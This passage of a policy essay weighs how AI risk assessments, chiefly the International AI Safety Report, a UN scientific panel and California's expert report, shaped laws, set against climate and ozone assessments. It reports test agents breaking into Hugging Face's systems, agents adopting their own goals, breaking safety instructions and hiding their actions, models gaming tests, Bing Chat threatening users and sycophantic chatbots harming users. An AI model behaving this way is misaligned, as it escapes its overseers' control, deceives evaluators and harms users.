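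Hai also analysed which countries supported or opposed each other in the approval meetings. Large polluters clashed more often with one another than with vulnerable countries, and they mainly disagreed about how to share the cost of cutting emissions. Hai's evidence suggests, but does not establish, that as climate science becomes more certain, governments argue less about how serious the problem is and more about who should pay. *Government influence in information production in international organizations* (2025) similarly found that governments concentrate their written comments on passages likely to have consequences at home.

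Governments may also gain influence through the scientists who handle their comments. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) studied the 2022 summary on cutting emissions. Authors were more likely to accept comments from the government of the country where they worked. Direct pressure seems an unlikely cause, because authors employed by governments showed no such preference. Crippa and Bayer think academics favour these comments because they hope for research funding or prestigious appointments. But in a survey experiment that varied which government was said to have sent a comment, authors did not favour their own. Crippa and Bayer argue that this was because the experiment made each choice too easy to trace to one person. Officials and scientists in the same country may also simply rely on the same research, which would explain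 why authors accepted more of their own government's comments on the summary.

In exchange for this influence, governments are supposed to accept the result. Geden (2025) writes that UN climate negotiators do not usually question the agreed summaries. Campaigners have begun to use the summaries as evidence in court, where a government may find it awkward to dispute wording it approved. But the claim that approval gives governments a sense of ownership relies heavily on the word of people who helped run the process. After approving the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had it noted in the minutes that it did not endorse all the findings. At that year's UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

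### The dispute over the next IPCC reports

IPCC members must also agree on publication dates, and they have been unable to do so for the three main reports of the seventh assessment. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of progress every five years, and the next one ends at a UN conference in late 2028. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement sets no deadline for the experts who are supposed to inform the stocktake.

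Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, describes the two camps. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, which they say would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part. The concern about time is reasonable, since the panel chose its authors only in August 2025. But the poorest countries and small islands, which have some of the smallest ministries, prefer the faster schedule. Saudi Arabia and Russia also export oil and gas, so they have an interest in a weaker stocktake.

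*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four report schedules that were under consideration in October 2026. The quickest would deliver the reports on climate science, impacts and emissions cuts in May, July and September 2028. The slowest would delay the last two until April and July 2029. Even on the quickest schedule, only the climate science report would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, although the other two could still inform ministers at the conference.

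The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said all the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on a timetable before the end of 2026. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that October's meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without an agreed timetable. The meeting also left the panel in what Carbon Brief called a "serious funding crisis".

Governments resumed the talks online and on 4 December agreed on a budget for 2027, but they postponed talks on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)). Skea found the discussions encouraging. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on climate science, called the IPCC's press release about the agreement "misleading", because work could continue only "under very difficult conditions". If Skea's deadline was accurate, at least one of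 the reports will miss the 2028 conference.

### Do stronger links attract more pressure?

The harder a report is to ignore, the more people can gain by influencing it. Suppose a cancer warning would cost a company $50 million in sales, and lobbying the experts could reduce the chance of an adverse finding by 10 percentage points. The lobbying is worth $5 million if an adverse finding automatically leads to a warning, but only $2.5 million if regulators act on half of such findings.

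The amount at stake matters as much as the strength of the link between report and decision. Suppose a strict climate treaty would cost an oil exporter $100 billion, and one sentence in an IPCC summary makes the treaty a tenth of a percentage point more likely. Deleting that sentence is worth $100 million to the exporter. These figures are invented, but they help explain why governments put so much effort into a summary that does not bind them.

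The cases fit this argument but don't prove it, partly because writers tend to pick the links that led to disputes. Few of the chemicals on California's list have caused a dispute like the one over glyphosate. The legal weight of the US vaccine committee's votes gave Kennedy a reason to replace its members, but he also had other reasons.

An expert body can also be closed when lawmakers have no duty to respond to its reports. Congress had no such duty to the Office of Technology Assessment, and it closed the agency with little inconvenience to most members of Congress. A legal duty would have made closure slightly harder, because Congress would have had to change another law. But a legislature can repeal a duty it created. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the leader of Britain's Conservative Party, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which created the Climate Change Committee and its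 right to a response.

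## What have AI assessment reports changed so far?

No government is legally required to act on any of the AI reports discussed here, or even to reply to one. The closest thing to a legal link is a UN resolution that sends the UN AI panel's annual report to an intergovernmental meeting that makes no binding decisions. Any effect these reports have had came from somebody finding them convincing or useful. Most are less than two years old, so it is too soon to judge slow changes in how officials think.

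### The 2021 US commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI in defence and on competition with other countries. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission concluded that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era.

Nobody seems to have checked Tama and Kirchhoff's forecast that the government would act on about half of the recommendations, and the number that became law is uncertain. Some became law before the final report was published, because the commission had issued interim proposals with draft legal text and Congress put several of them into the defence authorisation act that took effect on 1 January 2021. That act made the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the deputy defence secretary and set up a task force to plan shared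 computing for researchers. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, which the commission had also urged. But Congress never created the White House technology council or the academy for government technologists that the commission wanted.

The Pentagon provisions look like instrumental use, because legislators could work from the commission's own draft. The commission deserves less credit for the other two measures. Stanford researchers had also campaigned for shared computing, and members of Congress introduced a semiconductor bill in 2020, before a worldwide chip shortage stopped production at car factories. The commission also had an easy subject, since few politicians object to helping their country compete, whereas the later reports deal mainly with what could go wrong.

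### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to commission a review of the safety of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. The mandate came from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Bengio names the IPCC as the inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. But governments do not approve any of the text. They nominate advisers who comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to change. The writers make no policy recommendations.

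An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, in time to inform a summit in Paris, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The writers published two shorter updates that autumn because the technology was changing quickly, and they published a second edition in February 2026.

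In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported more evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing had also become less reliable, since more models could tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing such risks, but most of these measures were voluntary.

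The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The 2025 report named the US Commerce Department among its backers. It came out nine days after President Trump took office, so the Biden administration had overseen nearly all of the American involvement. In 2026 American officials commented on drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version, as Bengio confirmed. The second edition names 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States. The Commerce Department did not explain the refusal, and the administration was leaving other international bodies at the time, so the refusal is weak evidence that it disputed the science. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so backing it does not mean agreeing with it.

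The Paris summit in February 2025 was governments' first chance to use the full report, and they made little use of it. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, whose short passage on safety mainly praised the earlier summits. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance complained at the summit that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, Computer Weekly reported. Britain, which had paid for the report, said the declaration did too little on national security.

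The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers much the same risks as the January 2025 report, but the report can't have put most of them on the EU's list. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code, which came out in July 2025, agree to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, already named weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control, and negotiators had settled the act's main terms in December 2023, a month after Bletchley.

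The report may still have influenced the steps the code sets out for companies to deal with them, but a match between the two texts would be hard to interpret. Bengio chaired the working group that drafted the code's technical safeguards, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 report, was a vice-chair of the group. They could have used the report as a source or written down what they already thought.

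Chinese law may offer better textual evidence of influence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of AI policy specialists held that July, without naming the speakers. Participants noted that the safety report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and guide further work on tracking risks. Shared categories are better evidence of influence than a shared list of familiar dangers, and adopting a report's categories is a typical form of conceptual use. But the summary does not name the law, and because the speakers are anonymous, outsiders can't ask them how the categories got there.

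The same participants thought that international discussions of AI risk had converged partly because of the major reports. They work in the field, so they have reason to believe that reports matter. Britain's record is less encouraging. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The second edition came out in February 2026 with a foreword by Britain's AI minister that called it an "essential tool", but the government had still not introduced a bill.

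On this evidence, the safety report's influence has been mostly conceptual, and no legal provision clearly comes from it alone. Some of that influence is also circular. At the launch of the UN panel's report in July 2026, Bengio spoke of an "evidence dilemma", the safety report's term for having to choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. He chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so his use of the term doesn't show that governments have adopted the idea.

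### California's two bills

California is the best place to look for a direct effect on a law, because its legislature passed one bill before a group of experts reported and another on the same subject afterward. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

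On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would advise him on rules for AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. The report did not endorse or oppose any particular bill. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

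| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Expert report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers write them, follow them and publish an edited copy | More public disclosure of safety practices | Large developers publish their plans and follow them |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | No audit; developers describe any use of outside assessors |
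| Incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | A system for reporting harmful events | Report to the state's emergency office within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Should have protection | Protected |
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm | No ban proposed | No ban |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat offences | No figure | $1 million per violation |

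The experts' report cannot have prompted Wiener to put whistleblower protection into SB 53, because he did so in February 2025, a few weeks before their draft appeared. In July, about three weeks after the final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and said he had based them on the report. The law's opening section credits the experts with "sound principles" and repeats several of them closely. This is strong evidence of the report's influence, but Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had contained versions of both duties, so the experts did not introduce either idea to him.

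The legislature did not adopt everything the experts supported. The July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, in line with the report's support for outside evaluation, but legislators dropped the requirement before the final vote. The law also lacks the legal protection that the experts wanted for outside researchers who test models, and both omissions suited AI companies.

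In June 2025, days before California's expert group published its final report, New York's legislature passed a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. New York had no similar expert group. Its bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. New York's legislators did not need a report of their own to demand disclosure, and California's probably would have passed another bill without one too.

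The report probably mattered most in making a bill acceptable to Newsom. He had rejected a ban and heavy penalties before the experts started work, so Wiener already had good reason to write a lighter bill. From the report, Wiener could see which lighter measures the governor's own advisers supported. It also let Newsom sign a bill on a subject where he had vetoed one before, and describe it as building on work he had asked for. SB 53 is therefore the clearest instrumental use of a report on AI risks so far, though Newsom, who had picked the experts himself, also used the report symbolically.

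The participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues said that SB 53's incident-reporting rules also drew on the International AI Safety Report. This is plausible, but that report's effect is hard to separate from that of California's state report. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who led the writing of the state report, are also in the writing group for the 2026 international report.

### The UN AI panel

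Advisers to the secretary-general, António Guterres, first recommended the UN panel. They concluded that international talks on AI lacked a common factual basis, according to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

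The United States objected before the panel had written anything, so it can't have been objecting to the panel's findings. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier American statement at the Security Council as a sharp break with most other countries on AI. The United States was therefore likely to see the panel as illegitimate whatever the panel wrote.

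The members wrote a preliminary report in about six weeks and released it on 1 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its press release that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. It leaves out military uses. Mila notes that the panel found the evidence on the wider economy and the environment too uneven for firm conclusions.

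Bengio's co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, described the findings as "the minimum we all agree on", according to a United Nations transcript of the launch. When reporters asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would leave the panel's work "very politicized". But Guterres said "we can no longer say we did not know" and told governments not to wait.

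Five days later, the panel presented its report to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, so officials had little time to absorb it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* records delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The organisers had spent six months gathering more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The co-chairs' summary emphasises closing the gap between countries and building capacity, which governments had asked for before they saw the report.

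Some specialists at the July meeting thought the report had nevertheless helped the UN talk about safety and security as well as capacity. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. Even the United States took part, with a White House adviser speaking about adoption and economic growth, but its attendance does not show that it used the panel's evidence. It is too early to tell whether the preliminary report has changed policy. Governments will have had ten months to read it by the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

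The panel's next publication was a short brief on a security breach. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The panel released the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, without waiting for final editing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes an immediate lesson, that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and a more serious concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found no assurance that people could reliably keep agents under control.

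On the same day, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway and Finland had organised. They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents, and asked UN members to consider a new international institution. By late November, 32 countries had signed.

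The call mentions systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" and warnings from leading scientists and executives, but it doesn't name any report. It also doesn't use the brief's explanation that the breach combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The organisers must have agreed the text with most of the signatories before the brief came out. Panel members could have spoken to them earlier, but nothing in the text suggests they did.

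### The secretary-general's call for a framework

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

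Guterres's reasons, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), were that AI developers were raising the alarm themselves, that outages and cyberattacks had shown how fragile digital systems were, and that AI systems were behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate". The next day he told the Security Council that the panel "gives all countries the same evidence to work from" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

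He held his broader position before the panel existed. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. His use of the panel's authority was therefore symbolic, although nothing suggests that he misrepresented the science.

In Barbados, Guterres took one point more directly from the panel. He cited a brief it had released the day before on the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, because models often perform worse and can be less safe in languages such as those of Africa and the Caribbean. The brief gave him a good argument for addressing linguistic diversity, but the organisers had already announced a session on it, as Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported on 20 November. Nobody yet knows whether governments will write the framework, and Guterres leaves office at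 the end of December.

### Critics of the UN report

The preliminary report also drew criticism from people who want AI regulated. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the report's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". He compares it with the 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. That definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design, but the OECD dropped both in its 2023 revision. The EU's AI Act restored the idea that somebody designs a system's autonomy, and the UN panel left it out again.

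Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI seem to act by itself and hides the people who build it, so governments that borrow the definition may forget to hold companies responsible. He connects the problem to Bengio's interest in systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect. He thinks warnings about such systems advertise the industry's products. But such warnings can be correct even if they help companies with marketing.

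Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, so the panel does not ignore developers. A definition can also omit developers without freeing them from responsibility. The AI Act's definition leaves out who sets a system's objectives, but other articles impose detailed duties on the companies that provide AI.

His view that definitions spread is better supported. The AI Act took most of its definition of AI from the OECD's non-binding text, and SB 53 also refers to systems that "infer" from the "input" they receive, for "explicit or implicit objectives". If a later law describes AI as something that perceives, learns and acts, the UN panel will be a likely source. That would count as influence, though perhaps not the kind the panel's members hoped for.

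Other critics questioned the panel's evidence and priorities. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the panel criticises AI developers' safety assessments but relies heavily on developers' data for its own claims about capabilities. They also say that it smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to document, and gave catastrophic risks more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems without explaining why. Dignum did not oppose the idea of a panel, and had served on the body that recommended creating it. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, did oppose it, calling it redundant because other UN agencies already cover the subject.

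These objections concern credibility and legitimacy, and differ from the American one. Handling disagreement more openly might satisfy Tucker and colleagues, but it would not satisfy a government that rejects the UN's role altogether.

### Did incidents matter more than reports?

Incidents and public concern may explain much of what governments did in 2026. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised AI at the General Assembly that September, compared with three in 2017. Most of that rise can be explained without expert reports, since few voters in 2017 had used anything like a chatbot. The specialists who met in July also said that people across Western countries had negative attitudes to AI and worried most about job losses.

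In February, Bengio and colleagues warned that models were exploiting loopholes in tests, and governments did little about it. After the Hugging Face breach, leaders of 20 countries asked for mandatory testing. This order of events also suggests that the breach gave politicians a reason to act on the warning, as a later event did for the Hart–Rudman commission's proposal for a homeland security agency.

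The US record also makes it harder to credit the reports with changing policy. The Trump administration declined to back the 2026 safety report and voted against the UN panel, but it still tightened its oversight of the most capable models. On 2 June it set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its newest models worldwide for 18 days. The UN panel had not published anything by then. But American officials had their own intelligence agencies and technical staff to advise them, and smaller governments may depend much more on international reports.

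Concern about AI did not move every government towards stricter rules. In the same summer, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, by 16 months. Those duties have little to do with agents escaping a test, so the delay is better evidence of pressure from business than of whether European officials believed the reports.

How governments respond to an incident also depends on how they interpret it. A government could have treated the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary hack and asked companies for better passwords and firewalls. The September call was for independent evaluation of AI models and an international institution, which makes more sense if leaders feared losing control of the systems. Years of assessments may have prepared them to see the breach that way. But Bengio and other scientists had also been warning about loss of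 control in speeches, interviews and open letters since 2023, and officials may have got the idea from those instead.

The framework Guterres wants would make these explanations easier to tell apart. If it covers only stolen data and network security, governments will have treated the breach much like any other. If it requires evaluators to check an agent's goals, abilities and environment, its drafters probably read the panel's brief, which listed those three conditions together two months before Guterres called for the framework.

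## What makes AI harder to assess than ozone or climate?

AI changes faster than the atmosphere does, private companies hold most of the evidence about it, and experts disagree even about which of its dangers matter most. Governments deciding how much proof to wait for before acting therefore face worse conditions than the ozone negotiators did. Because of these differences, some lessons from the earlier cases apply to AI better than others.

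### How quickly a finding goes out of date

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an AI model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the record later rose to 7.8% and then to 30.2%. By early September it was 62.7%. In November, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported scores of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. All these scores come from the test's standard setup.

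An annual report published in April 2026 could have accurately told ministers that AI models were very poor at learning an unfamiliar game. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests this skill, then rose so much that the report would have been badly out of date long before the next edition. The rise doesn't by itself show that models became more dangerous, since ARC-AGI-3 only measures skill at games. But risk assessments rely on tests whose results can go out of date in the same way.

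Some parts of the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 became outdated faster than others. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. By the end of 2026, the best models often finished tasks that would take a day or more. The writers also judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Three months later, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The breach fell short of that definition, but it would probably have surprised a minister who had read only the February report. The report's warning that models were exploiting loopholes in tests has held up much better.

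Findings about AI go out of date sooner than findings about climate because developers keep redesigning AI systems. The academy's 1979 estimate of how much the earth would warm was still in use in 1990, while an AI test score describes a product that its maker may replace within months. This makes it risky to write an AI assessment's numbers into law, as New Zealand did with the IPCC's methane range. For example, some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold doesn't count.

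Even a new score can mislead, because it depends on the software used to run the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI reran the model with its own software, which kept the reasoning, and claimed a higher score than Opus 5's 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's software. ARC Prize prefers a common setup because it makes comparisons fair. But the higher score is often more useful for judging risk, because a determined attacker will also look for the software that makes a model perform best.

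### What outside evaluators can and cannot see

AI is harder to assess than ozone partly because developers own the systems that assessors want to examine. British scientists discovered the thinning ozone over Antarctica without needing a company's permission. DuPont knew more than regulators did about producing and replacing CFCs, but anyone with the right instruments could measure the atmosphere.

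Outside researchers can query a released model, read any safety documents its developer publishes and, if the model is open-weight, download and examine its trained parameters. But they usually can't see what data a company trained a model on, what went wrong during development or how the model performed in internal tests, according to Bengio and colleagues. Leading companies also use more capable models internally than the ones they release. Building a comparable model to check a company's claims would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

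Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, including protecting their models from theft, but it also makes their safety claims harder to check. For example, researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but an evaluator who can't see the data has to take the company's word that it filtered the data. Testers with limited access often miss faults, so a clean result from them is weak evidence of safety.

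Information about incidents is just as patchy. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers in their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Some of the evidence assessors want may therefore not exist even inside the companies.

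Independent experts are hard to find too. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla that a large majority of academic computer scientists had worked for big technology companies or received money from them. Such ties make it harder to assemble a panel that critics of the industry will trust, even though the ties don't prove bias.

The ozone treaty's technology panels wrote good reports with company experts, but this is harder to do for AI. A refrigerator maker could test a CFC substitute itself, while a bank that uses an AI model knows how well it handles loan applications but not what happened in training. The ozone companies also had to comply with a treaty, which gave them a reason to share what they knew. Disclosure rules in California and the EU may begin to give AI companies a similar reason, but the rules are too new for anyone to know how much the companies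 will reveal.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 people from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

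The experts did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again on the assumption that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
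| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. "Catastrophic" included financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so these figures are not necessarily forecasts of mass death. A loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm on their scale might not be equivalent.

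The averages also hide how much the experts disagreed. If eight experts out of ten put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the other two put it at 85%, the average is 21%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for risks without precedent, such as AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. When the experts each picked their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

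A different panel might have given quite different answers. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. Specialists also tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. Of the 211 experts in the study's regional breakdown, 79% came from Europe or North America, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Governments in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean could reasonably object, as participants from developing countries did in the early years of the IPCC, that the panel left them out.

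Governments can act despite this kind of disagreement. They signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. The experts in the Delphi study largely agreed that governments and the developers of general-purpose models were mainly responsible for addressing most of the risks. Saeri and colleagues think the experts' remaining disagreements about responsibility were mostly about values, so more research would not settle them.

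### Why AI risk is hard to model

Climate scientists can check their models against past temperatures, and insurers can check flood models against flood records. Nobody can check a model this way for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses this and other unsolved problems, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. It concentrates on cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and some kinds of loss of control.

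The risk from AI is hard to estimate partly because the steps in an attack are not independent. Suppose a cyberattack has three steps, and a hacker using AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are unrelated, the whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. But if all three depend on the same skill, so that an AI model good enough for one is good enough for the others, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Most existing risk models treat the steps as unrelated, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Measuring these connections takes a lot of work, since a risk model with 10 uncertain quantities has 45 pairs to consider.

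Most models also describe a single moment, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Modellers can study only a small share of the possible attacks, so their totals may be too low. They need to know how often attacks would succeed without AI, which is getting harder to measure as more attackers use it. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part.

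Because of these problems, AI negotiators have nothing like the RAINS model, which European governments used to help divide up their sulphur cuts. The EU's code of practice already calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts have not agreed on what that is. Several of the paper's writers helped develop the two methods it compares, so they have an interest in the field's growth, though they are frank about its weaknesses.

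Less ambitious uses of risk models look more promising. Researchers can test part of a model by giving some novice hackers access to an AI system and comparing them with others who work without it. Two models may also produce different estimates of the expected damage even though the same safeguard would prevent the most damage in both. That could be enough for a government to choose where to spend money, but not to decide whether a system is safe to release.

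### The evidence dilemma

This uncertainty leaves governments with the evidence dilemma of whether to act on weak evidence or wait and perhaps act too late. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early is also risky, because rules that don't work or do harm can be hard to remove.

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before acting is not neutral. The available evidence favours some conclusions over others, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers can measure test scores more easily than slow changes in society. An unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. Industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, when Congress was considering rules on tobacco, a cancer doctor told it that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence".

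Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a duty to report incidents is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and Britain only one.

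Casper and colleagues criticized, among other work, a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted "a high evidentiary standard" for policies that would be hard to reverse. They called its proposals too vague and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry. Many of the same people later wrote a paper in *Science* that is closer to their critics' position. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), they argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to speed up that work. Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, adds that governments can help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

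Both groups therefore want governments to require or support the production of evidence. They still differ mainly over what to do if the evidence stays weak. Bommasani's group worries more about committing to the wrong policy, while Casper's group worries more about a demand for proof that nobody can meet.

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That was a reasonable objection to the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. But the veto also delayed the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, which would have produced some of the evidence he wanted. Those duties became law only when he signed SB 53. All three academics who advised Newsom after the veto co-wrote the Science paper.

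Process rules have drawbacks too, which Casper and colleagues probably understate. They call the harm from making a few companies register a model unnecessarily "practically negligible", and note that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what they propose. A small company without a compliance department may find the same duties much harder. A required test can also go out of date. If a law in March 2026 had required extra checks for any model that scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-3, it would have covered no models that month and several of the best by November, without anyone having shown that skill at the benchmark's games makes a model dangerous. Worse, a company whose model passed a poor test could advertise it as safe.

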